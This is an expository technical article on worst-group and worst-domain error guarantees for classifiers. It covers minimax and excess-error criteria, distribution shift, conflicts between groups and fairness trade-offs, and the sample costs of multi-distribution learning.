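# Worst-group and worst-domain guarantees for classifiers, and why uniform guarantees are hard

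## What a worst-group guarantee promises

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or "abusive" or "acceptable" to an online comment. In machine learning, a program chooses the rule by fitting it to correctly labeled examples. Developers then measure its error, the share of new cases it labels wrongly. This error is an average over a population, so it can be small even if the classifier fails most of the time at one hospital, in one language or on one part of the population. A worst-group guarantee rules this out by showing, through a proof or a test, that the error stays below a target on every group or domain in a stated family. Statisticians and computer scientists study when such guarantees exist, how much data and computation they require, and how much they reduce average accuracy. Some versions are easy to achieve,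 while others are impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of cases in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and on 40% of cases in the remaining 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or 95.1%. Someone who sees only that figure can't tell this classifier from one that is 95.1% accurate for everyone. A group with share p and error e adds p × e to the average error, so if the average error is ε, the group's error can be as high as ε/p. Here the average error is 4.9%, which is consistent with an error as high as 98% in the small group.

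Real classifiers show the same pattern. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard neural network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The background was a spurious feature, meaning that it predicted the label in most of the training data but not in every group. Accuracy can also differ between regions. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing classifiers under changed conditions, includes a task of classifying land use from satellite images. A model labelled 55.3% of the images from the Americas correctly and 32.8% of those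 from Africa.

### Three measures of error

In this section, x is an input, y is its correct label and h is a classifier. A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, treated as a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y). The error of h on that domain, err_P(h), is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair drawn from P. A group is a named part of a population, such as patients over 70, and the error of h on a group is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair drawn from that group. Groups may overlap, since a patient can be both over 70 and female. Much of the mathematics treats groups and domains alike, but they differ in how researchers obtain the data. A sample from a whole population may contain very few members of a rare group, whereas a researcher can often decide how many cases to collect from each hospital.

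Three quantities recur, and each answers a different question.

- Average error, the sum of p_g × err_g(h) over non-overlapping groups g with population shares p_g: how often is the classifier wrong in the population as it stands? Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises this average on the training data.
- Largest group error, max_g err_g(h): how badly does the classifier do on the group where it does worst? The minimax classifier makes this number as small as possible.
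- Excess error, err_g(h) − min_f err_g(f), where f ranges over a hypothesis class, the set of classifiers open to the learner or serving as its benchmark: how much of the group's error could a better choice have avoided?

Excess error matters because some errors are unavoidable. If doctors at one hospital disagree so often that even the best possible rule would match their labels on only 80% of scans, that hospital has a Bayes error of 20%, and no amount of data will bring a classifier down to a 10% target there. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out that the noisiest source can then determine the largest error, so that training for the worst case concentrates on that source because of its noise. Their setting is regression, the prediction of numbers instead of labels, but the same problem arises in classification.

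*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which the two worst-case measures lead to different choices. One source always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both sources, and its loss is the squared distance between that estimate and the value that appears.

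| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, coin source | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Judged by the largest loss across the two sources, 0.6 is better than 0.3, even though 0.3 is close to the best choice for both. Nearly all the loss on the coin source is noise that neither estimate can remove.

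Excess error is not always the better guide, though. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a model with errors of 0.5 and 0.9 on two domains, and another with errors of slightly more than 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third model sets the benchmark on the first domain, with no error, but fails completely on the second. The model whose largest excess error is smallest is then the first, by a tiny margin, but most people would prefer the second. A small excess error can also mean only that the hypothesis class is poor. If the best classifier in the class errs on 45% of a group, another can match it and still be nearly worthless to that group. And because different groups can have different best classifiers, there may be no single classifier with zero excess error on every group.

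### Four promises of rising difficulty

The weakest guarantee covers k groups that are named before training and represented in the data. Under this guarantee, the largest of the k group errors is below the target.

A guarantee about new mixtures covers the same groups in proportions not fixed in advance. For example, patients over 70 may be 5% of cases in the training data and 40% at a clinic in a retirement town. This is called subpopulation shift, where the groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

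A promise about every group in a large family is harder still. The number of groups grows rapidly when attributes are combined, as Deng and Hsu (2024) observe for race, sex and age in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a description may require, exclude or ignore, there are 3^10 = 59,049 describable groups. Needing data in proportion to that number would be hopeless, but needing it in proportion to the logarithm, about 11, might be practical. The family can even be infinite, or its groups may not have been named. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole, and show that the expected loss of the worst one equals the conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure from finance. This is a severe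 standard for right-or-wrong error because the worst subpopulation can include all the mistakes, so an average error of 4.9% with α = 5% again gives a worst-group error of 98%. Useful guarantees of this sort need a finer measure of loss or some restriction on what counts as a group.

The last promise concerns domains that contributed no training data, the problem of domain generalisation. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) defines it precisely. A learner receives data from domains drawn at random from a wider collection, and must return a classifier whose error is at most τ on all but a share γ of that collection. This covers nearly every domain of the kind sampled rather than every domain, but it is still much stronger than a low average error across domains. An average error of 0.25 could mean perfect performance on three quarters of the domains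 and total failure on the rest. Benchmarks often use the average anyway. Koh and colleagues typically aim for the lowest average error on unseen domains, and use the largest error only for subpopulation shift.

### Why new mixtures cost nothing extra

Going from a list of groups to all their mixtures looks like a large step, because there are infinitely many mixtures. For error it is no step at all. Let the new population contain group g with weight q_g, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A random case comes from group g with probability q_g, and the classifier then errs with probability err_g(h), so

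err_Q(h) = q_1 err_1(h) + … + q_k err_k(h).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest group error, and it equals that error when all the weight is on the worst group. The largest error over all mixtures is therefore the largest group error. In the opening example, with group errors of 2% and 60%, the population error is 4.9% at the original shares, 31% when the groups are equal in size, and 60% when only the small group is left. Sagawa and colleagues use this identity to simplify distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to minimise the largest expected loss over a set of possible distributions. In their version, Group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the named groups, so the training program only needs to track the k group losses.

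The same holds for excess error. For any fixed rival classifier f, the difference err(h) − err(f) on a mixture of the groups is also a weighted average of its values on the groups, so it cannot exceed its largest value on a single group. Freni and colleagues proved the corresponding result for squared error in regression.

The identity depends on how one measures performance. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) warns that the usual argument fails for losses that are ratios of expectations, since these are not linear in the mixture. The conclusion still holds for a plain ratio such as precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, because the pooled ratio always lies between the group ratios. But it can fail for measures of ranking. Suppose a model scores sick patients 0.9 and healthy ones 0.8 at one hospital, and 0.3 and 0.2 at another. Within each hospital, every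 sick patient outranks every healthy one. In an equal mix of the two hospitals, with half the patients sick at each, a random sick patient outranks a random healthy one only 75% of the time.

The identity concerns true errors, but in practice a developer sees only errors on a sample. The bird classifier's worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% in training but 60.0% on new images.

### What can change between training and use

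The mixture argument assumes that each group's distribution stays fixed, but in practice it may change too. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on. We can model an example as an input drawn first and then its label, p(x) × p(y|x), or as a label drawn first and then an input that fits it, p(y) × p(x|y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the standard kinds of shift as changes to one of these factors.

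Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking them to labels, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients, but the probability of disease given a particular X-ray doesn't change.

Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier whose training data contain 0.1% positive cases and which, in January, flags 5% of patients. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many people are ill more than it changes what the illness looks like. But it still changes how likely a patient with a given symptom is to be ill. If 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients cough, a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of pneumonia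 when 0.1% of patients have it and a 32% chance when 5% do, so a classifier that learned the earlier figure will miss cases.

The third possibility is concept shift, in which the rule linking inputs to labels itself changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which might have been labeled "bacterial pneumonia" before 2020 and "COVID-19 pneumonia" afterwards.

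Subpopulation shift can take any of these forms, depending on how the groups relate to the data. If the input reveals the group, as when patients are grouped by age and their records include it, a change in group proportions produces a covariate shift. If the groups are the label classes, the change produces a label shift. If two hospitals label identical images by different conventions, and nothing in an image identifies its hospital, a change in the hospitals' shares of the data changes the rule relating images to labels.

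When the new domain supplies no labels, the task is impossible without some assumption about what stays fixed, as Lipton and colleagues state. For example, if the new domain reversed every label, a classifier with 2% error would then have 98% error. The inputs would look the same as before, so inspecting them could not reveal the change.

### How to read a guarantee

Theorems about learning need a measure of how flexible a hypothesis class is, usually the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "flag the patient if the temperature exceeds t" have d = 1. A single patient can be flagged or not, depending on t, but with two patients at different temperatures, no value of t flags the cooler one without also flagging the warmer one. Rules that divide a two-dimensional chart with a straight line have d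 = 3.

Choosing well from a more flexible class, one with a larger d, takes more examples. When some member of the class makes no errors, the best methods have an expected error of at most d/n after n examples, as Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) recall in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, that is 1%. When no member is perfect, the excess error on a group shrinks more slowly, roughly as the square root of d/n_g, where n_g is the number of examples from that group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bird dataset has 3,498 training images in its largest group and 56 in its smallest, so the margin for excess error is about eight times as wide for the smallest group.

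Most guarantees also hold only "with probability at least 1 − δ". This probability is over the random draw of the sample, and is not the chance that a particular patient gets the right label. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population. A random sample of 100 people misses the group entirely 37% of the time, and no method can learn about a group from a sample that excludes it. It takes about 300 people to bring that risk below 5%. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 means that if many teams each drew their own sample and followed the same procedure, on average at most one in twenty would get a classifier that fails to meet the stated bound.

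It also matters whether the phrase applies to one group or to all of them. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Bergam and colleagues therefore prove one bound for a group chosen without looking at the sample, and a weaker one that holds for all groups simultaneously, even if an adversary picks the group after seeing the learner's errors.

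A claim about the worst group can rest on a theorem, a benchmark score or a test-set certificate. A theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has observed. The result of Dwork and colleagues applies to any collection of domains on which some classifier in the class already does well everywhere, but it takes evidence to show that a given set of hospitals meets this condition. A benchmark score, like the 32.8% on African satellite images, needs no such assumption and describes one model on one fixed set of test cases. A test-set certificate uses a fresh random sample from the group to compute an upper limit on the true error of one finished classifier. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 60 sampled patients over 70, for example, the limit for that group is below 5%, at δ = 0.05. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) calls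 for this general kind of certification before deployment, and extends it from named groups to the worst subpopulation that a chosen variable can pick out, at the risk of being overly conservative. Such a limit holds only for the population that supplied the sample, and a new scanner or labelling convention is enough to void it.

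## When groups conflict, and what the worst group costs the average

Some targets are impossible to meet however much data a developer collects, because no classifier meets them on every group at once. This can happen even if each group is easy to classify on its own.

Suppose everyone in a population has the same input, so a classifier cannot tell them apart. The correct label is 1 for one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and 0 for the other group. A classifier that always answers 1 has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. One that tosses a fair coin has an accuracy of 50% in both groups, and therefore on average.

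The classifier can also randomize between these two options. If it answers 1 with probability t, it is right with probability t in the large group and 1 − t in the small one.

| Chance of answering 1 | Large group | Small group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

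When the large group has a 90% share, each extra point of worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy by 0.8 points. For a share of p, the loss is 2p − 1 points, which is nearly 1 when the other group is tiny and zero when the groups are the same size. There is no reason to go below 50% in the first column, since worst-group and average accuracy both fall there.

With many different inputs, the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy becomes a curve. Suppose that on one input the classifier's answer is right for m% of the population and wrong for a smaller n%, all in the small group. Reversing the answer lowers average accuracy by m − n points. A developer who wants to help the small group would therefore start with inputs where m and n are almost equal, and leave the 90-to-10 cases until last. The first gains for the worst group lower average accuracy only slightly, and later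 gains lower it more. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, trace this curve by minimising the average error while keeping every group's error below a cap γ. Without randomisation the curve could have dents, but a developer can fill them by choosing between two classifiers at random, which gives any point on the straight line between them.

### A floor under the larger error

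The coin example is an extreme case of a general limit. Let two domains have the same distribution of inputs, but let them label some inputs differently, and let these disputed inputs make up a share q of the cases in each. Whatever a classifier answers on a disputed input, it is wrong in at least one of the domains. Adding up over all disputed inputs gives

err_1(h) + err_2(h) ≥ q,

so the larger of the two errors is at least q/2. Randomising does not get around this, because a classifier that gives domain 1's answer with probability t can give domain 2's answer with probability at most 1 − t. In the coin example every input is in dispute, so q = 1 and the floor is 50%.

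When the domains have different input distributions, each disputed input is weighted by the smaller of its probabilities in the two domains. Two hospitals might each have 20% of their cases in the disputed region but have no images in common. The floor is then zero, because a classifier can follow each hospital's convention on that hospital's images.

The floor also has a version for noisy labels. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) consider domains that share their inputs and differ only in how they assign labels. They prove that the total variation distance between two such domains, the largest gap between the probabilities the domains give to any event, equals the average disagreement between their label probabilities. This average can replace q, because on each input the two error probabilities sum to at least the gap between the label probabilities.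 For two annotators who each label consistently, the average is the rate at which they disagree, which a developer can measure by giving both the same cases. If doctors from two hospitals disagree on 12% of scans, no classifier that sees only the scan can have an error below 6% by both hospitals' standards.

The floor can change when the population changes. In a simulation, Venkatesh and colleagues gave two labellers different cut-offs and moved a population of inputs along the scale. The distance between the domains rose sharply when the population reached the inputs between the two cut-offs, where the labellers disagree. A developer who tests on clear-cut cases may therefore find almost no conflict, then find a lot at a clinic that specialises in borderline cases.

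Some methods deliberately remove the differences between two domains by converting inputs into a representation, a set of computed features, that has the same distribution in both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a related lower bound on the joint error of any such method. For example, suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 40% at another. If the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier flags the same share of patients at both. Each hospital's error is at least the gap between the share flagged and the share who are ill, so the two errors must sum to at least 30%.

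### Why groups conflict

A classifier's accuracy can differ between groups because group membership is hidden, because the hypothesis class is too small to fit every group, or because some groups have noisier labels. These causes have different remedies, and a table of accuracies does not show which cause is responsible.

**Hidden membership** is the problem in the coin example. If the input revealed the group, a classifier could be right about everyone. More generally, the Bayes classifier gives each input its most likely label. When the input includes the group, the classifier chooses separately for each combination of group and other features, so its answer for a 75-year-old has no effect on a 30-year-old, and it reaches the lowest possible error on every group at once. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) shows this geometrically by plotting one group's error against the other's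 for every possible classifier. If the input reveals membership, the points fill a rectangle whose lower-left corner is best for both groups. The paper also proves that a shared best point exists when membership is hidden but people with the same input have the same chance of each label whichever group they belong to.

The groups of bird photographs in the previous section do not really conflict. The bird determines the label whatever the background, so a classifier that relied on the bird would be right in all four groups. The network's failures on the worst group came from what it learned, not from a trade-off between groups.

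Many cases lie between full and zero visibility. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, derive the best compromise for two standard measures of loss, assuming unlimited data and an unlimited class. If the developer gives group a the weight μ_a, the best predicted probability of label y is

h(y|x) = Σ_a μ_a p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σ_a μ_a p(x|a),

where p(x|a) is how common the input is in group a and p(y|x,a) is the label's probability in that group. An input that occurs in only one group gets that group's own answer, whatever the weights. The weights matter only where groups share inputs and differ in their labels.

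Developers can't always give a model group membership as an input. Sometimes membership depends on the label the model has to predict. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care and treated patients who died as separate groups, because ordinary training gave inaccurate predictions for them. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 19.0% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. The law can also restrict the use of group membership. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. Such rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Liang and colleagues show that if the designer chooses the algorithm, adding group identity to its inputs can't raise the error of the group that was worse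 off, however the designer weighs accuracy against equality.

**A hypothesis class that is too small** creates a conflict between groups even when group membership is known. Suppose the right cut-off for fever is 38.0 °C for younger patients and 37.5 °C for those over 70. A rule of the form "flag the patient if the temperature exceeds t" will misjudge some patients, even if the record includes age. A rule that uses both age and temperature fits both groups. Deng and Hsu give a similar example with two overlapping groups and linear classifiers, where the best line for one group is far from the best line for the other. They therefore let the learner return a classifier from outside the class.

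A richer class needs more data, and too little data can also create conflict between groups. Fallah and colleagues study a single linear model that predicts a number for two groups. With unlimited data, a designer who weights the two groups' errors gets exactly the balance those weights imply. With a finite sample, one group's error may rise and the other's fall while the weighted error rises only slightly, so the designer gets a different balance from the one they chose. Part of the problem comes from not knowing each group's input distribution, and this part grows with the difference between the groups' true models. If that difference is large and the input distributions are unknown, it is best to collect similar amounts of data from both groups, even if the designer cares more about one.

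**Unequal label noise** creates a gap in error rates between groups even when the same rule is best for both. Liang and colleagues give an example with a yes-or-no score, where the best rule for both groups is to predict whatever the score indicates. This rule errs on 1/4 of one group and 1/3 of the other, because the score is less informative about the second group. A better measurement could help the second group, but no other rule based on the same score would.

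### The minimax theorem

How low can the worst group's error go? The previous section showed that a classifier's error on any mixture of groups is at most its largest group error. Every mixture therefore gives a floor: if even the Bayes classifier has an error of 20% on some mixture, every classifier has an error of at least 20% on some group. The minimax theorem adds that, for a finite list of groups, the highest of these floors is attainable:

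min_h max_g err_g(h) = max_w min_h Σ_g w_g err_g(h).

Here h ranges over randomised classifiers and w over the weights of a mixture. The best worst-case error equals the Bayes error under the least favourable mixture, which is the mixture with the highest Bayes error. If the developer must choose from a limited class, or at random among its members, the lowest error in that class replaces the Bayes error. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022) state the general finite version in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, and *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) proves a version for prediction over a convex, closed set of distributions.

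In the coin example, a mixture with weight w on the large group has a Bayes error equal to the smaller of w and 1 − w. This error is highest at w = 1/2, where it equals the coin's 50% error in both groups. The q/2 floor follows similarly. In an equal mixture of two domains with the same inputs, each disputed input has each label half the time, so the Bayes error is q/2 if the labels are otherwise noiseless. A classifier that tosses a coin on disputed inputs achieves this error in both domains.

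The theorem depends on randomisation. In the coin example, a deterministic classifier must answer either 1 or 0, so its worst-group error is 100%. When inputs are more varied, a deterministic classifier may do almost as well as a randomised one, but finding it can be computationally hard.

Knowing the least favourable mixture is not enough to find the minimax classifier. When the two groups have equal weight, always answering 1 has the same 50% error as the coin, so it is also a Bayes classifier for that mixture. A developer who reweights the data and trains once could get a classifier that fails one group completely.

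Diana and colleagues avoid this by turning the theorem into a repeated game. In each round, a regulator sets weights on the groups and a learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its error. The final classifier picks one of the rounds' models at random each time it is used. In the coin example, the learner answers 1 until the small group outweighs the large one, then switches back and forth between 0 and 1, so the final classifier approaches a fair coin. For K groups, the largest group error is within ε of the best possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds, or about 416 for eight groups and ε = 0.05. This assumes that the learner solves each round exactly. No efficient method is known for doing so in general when each answer is scored as right or wrong, so they train on a smoother loss and call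 the result a principled heuristic.

With infinitely many groups or domains, the equality can fail, so guarantees need extra conditions. In an example from Duanmu and colleagues, two players each name a fraction 1/n, and the smaller fraction wins. Whoever moves second can nearly always win, even if the first player randomises, so the two sides of the equality differ.

### When the noisiest group takes over

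The theorem applies to raw error, so the noisiest group can determine which classifier is chosen. Suppose a developer is choosing between two classifiers for use in two hospitals of equal size, and the second hospital's labels are very noisy.

| Classifier | Error, clean hospital | Error, noisy hospital | Average error | Largest error | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 32% | 1% |
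| B | 25% | 31% | 28% | 31% | 24% |

B is better when judged by its largest error, even though it lowers error by one point at the noisy hospital and raises it by 24 points at the clean one. This trade-off arises in the repeated game because the noisy hospital's error stays above 30% whatever the learner does. Its weight therefore keeps growing relative to the clean hospital's, until errors at the clean hospital hardly count.

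Agarwal and Zhang respond by minimising the largest excess error, or regret, which leads to A in this example. They also prove a guarantee for a learner with n examples from one training distribution. If no target domain makes any kind of example more than B times as common as in training, the largest excess error is at most the smallest achievable value plus a margin of order B/√n. So if one classifier is nearly the best in its class on every domain, the method finds one that is almost as good. However, the developer must also estimate the best error on each domain, which means fitting a separate classifier for each.

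The minimax theorem still holds after this subtraction. If b_g is the best error on group g, the smallest achievable largest excess error is

max_w [ min_h Σ_g w_g err_g(h) − Σ_g w_g b_g ].

The bracketed term is the extra error, on a given mixture, from using one classifier for everybody instead of the best one for each group. Hidden group membership increases this term, but unequal noise alone does not. Subtracting each group's best error doesn't help when membership is hidden. In the coin example each group's best error is zero, so the excess error equals the raw error and the lower bound is still 50%.

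Even when all domains share a best classifier, the strength of a guarantee depends on the benchmark used. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study k domains that have the same Bayes classifier but different amounts of noise. If the noise levels are 5% and 30%, the usual minimax benchmark is 30% for both, so a learner could meet it with 30% error on the less noisy domain. Requiring the error on each domain to be within ε of that domain's own Bayes error rules this out but takes more data. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is at least proportional to k√d/ε, plus other terms, where d is the VC dimension. This bound holds even if the learner may return a different classifier for each domain.

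### Equality by making people worse off

A developer could also aim for equal errors, but this can be done by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this because they measure only the gap between groups. In cancer screening, for example, a method could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group with the higher detection rate, without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that this harms people needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern for them, and does not serve the aims of equality law or of most theories of distributive justice. They propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which cap the harm in each group.

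*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) illustrates the underlying objection to equality with ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If each person got an equal share of four units, everyone would die. Alternatives to equality include maximin, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, and sufficiency, which requires everyone to reach an adequate level. A minimax classifier corresponds to maximin, and a fixed error target for every group is close to sufficiency.

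The levelling-down objection therefore has much less force against worst-group guarantees than against equal error rates. Martinez and colleagues prove that a classifier with equal errors is never better for any group than the minimax one. If a classifier has error c on every group, its largest group error is c. The minimax classifier makes the largest group error as small as possible, so its error on every group is at most c. Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error models on COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Florida, with groups defined by race and sex. Their minimax model had group errors between 0.295 and about 0.325, while the equal-error model had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 for every group. These are errors on the training data, so they show how well each method can fit that data rather than how it would do on new defendants.

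Some people accept levelling down. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less. They show that a designer who cares enough about the gap between two groups' errors could reasonably raise both, but only when the inputs favour one group so strongly that it has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that this choice is often justified in practice, and find that the field does not do the measurement or analysis needed to defend it.

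When resources are limited, taking from one group may be the only way to help another. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) study cases where the number of positive decisions, such as follow-up scans, is fixed and selecting more people from a group reduces the harm to it. They prove that minimising the largest harm then equalises harm across groups, because as long as one group is better off, some of its scans could go to a worse-off group. The better-off group's loss helps the worse-off group, so this is not levelling down in the sense that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

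A minimax classifier can also do needless harm, because only the largest error counts and a group with a lower error could be made worse off without affecting the score. Martinez and colleagues prevent this by requiring Pareto efficiency, which means that no other classifier is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. This does not solve the problem of noise. Classifier B at the two hospitals is Pareto efficient, since A is one point worse at the noisy hospital, so B would still win. The developer can avoid this outcome by using the cap γ from Diana and colleagues. Raising it from 31% to 32% allows A, which cuts the average error from 28% to 16.5%.

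## The cost of covering a known list of domains

The limits in the previous section hold even for a developer who knows every domain exactly. But developers usually learn about a domain from labelled examples, which cost money. Suppose a company wants a pneumonia classifier for 50 hospitals and can ask any of them for more labelled scans. Learning from each hospital separately would take 50 times as many scans as learning from one. Multi-distribution learning is the study of how many labelled examples a learner can save by using data from all the domains together.

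Suppose there are k domains and a hypothesis class of VC dimension d. OPT is the lowest worst-domain error that any classifier in the class achieves. The learner must return a classifier whose error is at most OPT + ε on every domain, and during training it can choose which domain supplies the next example. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced the problem for learners who share one underlying rule. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) treated Group DRO and fair federated learning, in which many institutions or devices train a shared model, as versions of the same task.

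The running example uses d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.01. Its sample sizes leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a study.

### When one classifier is right everywhere

If some classifier in the class makes no errors on any domain, then OPT = 0. One hospital then needs about d/ε = 10,000 examples, and 50 hospitals treated separately need dk/ε = 500,000. Blum and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer. The learner pools examples from all the hospitals in equal shares and fits a classifier whose average error across them is at most ε/2. Fewer than half of the hospitals can then have an error above ε, or the average would exceed ε/2. The learner tests the classifier at each hospital, assigns it to the hospitals where it passes, and repeats the process with the rest. With 50 hospitals, six rounds are enough. Each round needs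 about d/ε examples for fitting and 1/ε per remaining hospital for testing, so the first round needs about (d + k)/ε = 15,000.

This procedure can give different hospitals different classifiers. To get a single classifier, the learner can keep every hospital in the pool and adjust their weights. In *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018), the learner doubles the weight of each hospital that fails the test and runs about 5 log₂ k rounds for k hospitals, or about 30 rounds for 50 hospitals. The final classifier takes a majority vote among the 30 classifiers from these rounds.

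The vote works because no hospital fails in more than 10 of the 30 rounds. Suppose the learner fits the weighted mixture closely enough that the failing hospitals hold at most one-eighth of the total weight in each round. Only their weights double, so the total grows by at most one-eighth per round, from 50 to about 1,700 after 30 rounds. A hospital that failed 11 times would alone have a weight of 2¹¹ = 2,048, which is more than that total. At least 20 of the 30 classifiers are therefore good at each hospital. The vote is wrong only if at least 15 classifiers are wrong, which must include at least five good ones. If each good classifier has an error of at most τ, this happens on at most a fraction 4τ of cases.

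The rate (d + k)/ε omits a logarithmic factor. Blum and colleagues compared the number of samples needed for all k domains with the number needed for one, and proved that a ratio of order ln k is achievable with one classifier per domain and (ln k)² with a single classifier. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced the single-classifier ratio to order ln k and showed that no method can avoid that factor when k is at most polynomial in d.

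### A game against the hardest mixture

Learning, testing and dropping can fail when no classifier is perfect. Suppose OPT is 20%, and a classifier has an error of 22% at nine of ten hospitals and 2% at the tenth. Its average error is 20%, yet it misses a target of 21% at nine hospitals. The low error at the tenth hospital offsets the excess at the others, which could not happen if the target were close to zero.

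The main alternative is the repeated game from the previous section, but both players now have to work from samples. The domains start with equal weights. In each round, the learner draws examples from the weighted mixture and fits a classifier to them. The adversary then uses new examples to estimate this classifier's error on each domain, and multiplies each domain's weight by exp(η × its estimated error), where η is a small step size. As before, the final classifier chooses at random among the classifiers from all T rounds.

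With η = 0.1, the weight of a domain with 30% error grows about 2% per round relative to the weight of a domain with 10% error. If the gap in error persists for 100 rounds, the relative weight grows about sevenfold.

The guarantee follows from two facts. The best classifier in the class errs on at most a share OPT of every domain, and so of every mixture. The learner's classifier in each round therefore has an error of at most OPT, plus a small fitting error, on that round's mixture. The second fact is a standard property of multiplicative weights, the adversary's update rule: over T rounds, the average error on the adversary's mixtures is at most 2√(ln k/T) below the average error on any single domain. For every domain i, this gives

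(1/T) Σ_t err_i(h_t) ≤ OPT + fitting error + 2√(ln k/T),

where h_t is the classifier from round t. The left-hand side is the randomised classifier's error on domain i.

The game needs on the order of ln k/ε² rounds to make the last term about ε, or 39,000 rounds in the running example. If the learner draws (d + k)/ε² new examples in each round, the total is (d + k)/ε⁴, or 15 billion. This is far more than the dk/ε², or 50 million, needed to train a separate classifier for each domain.

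*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) removed the waste by reusing examples. Its learner stores examples from each domain in proportion to the highest weight the domain has reached, and adds more only when some domain's weight has at least doubled since the last addition. The final number of stored examples is about (d + k)/ε² times the sum of the domains' peak weights. If the domains took turns holding nearly all the weight, this sum would be close to k and the saving would disappear.

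Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum grows only logarithmically, because weights change slowly. A domain's weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from one-eighth of the total to one-quarter, and the whole game is only about ln k times as long. At most eight domains can hold an eighth of the weight at once, so the number that ever reach a quarter grows only with ln k. A more careful argument handles domains whose weights peak lower. The adversary also needs only about k examples per round to estimate errors, or k/ε² in total, because random mistakes in the estimates average out over many rounds.

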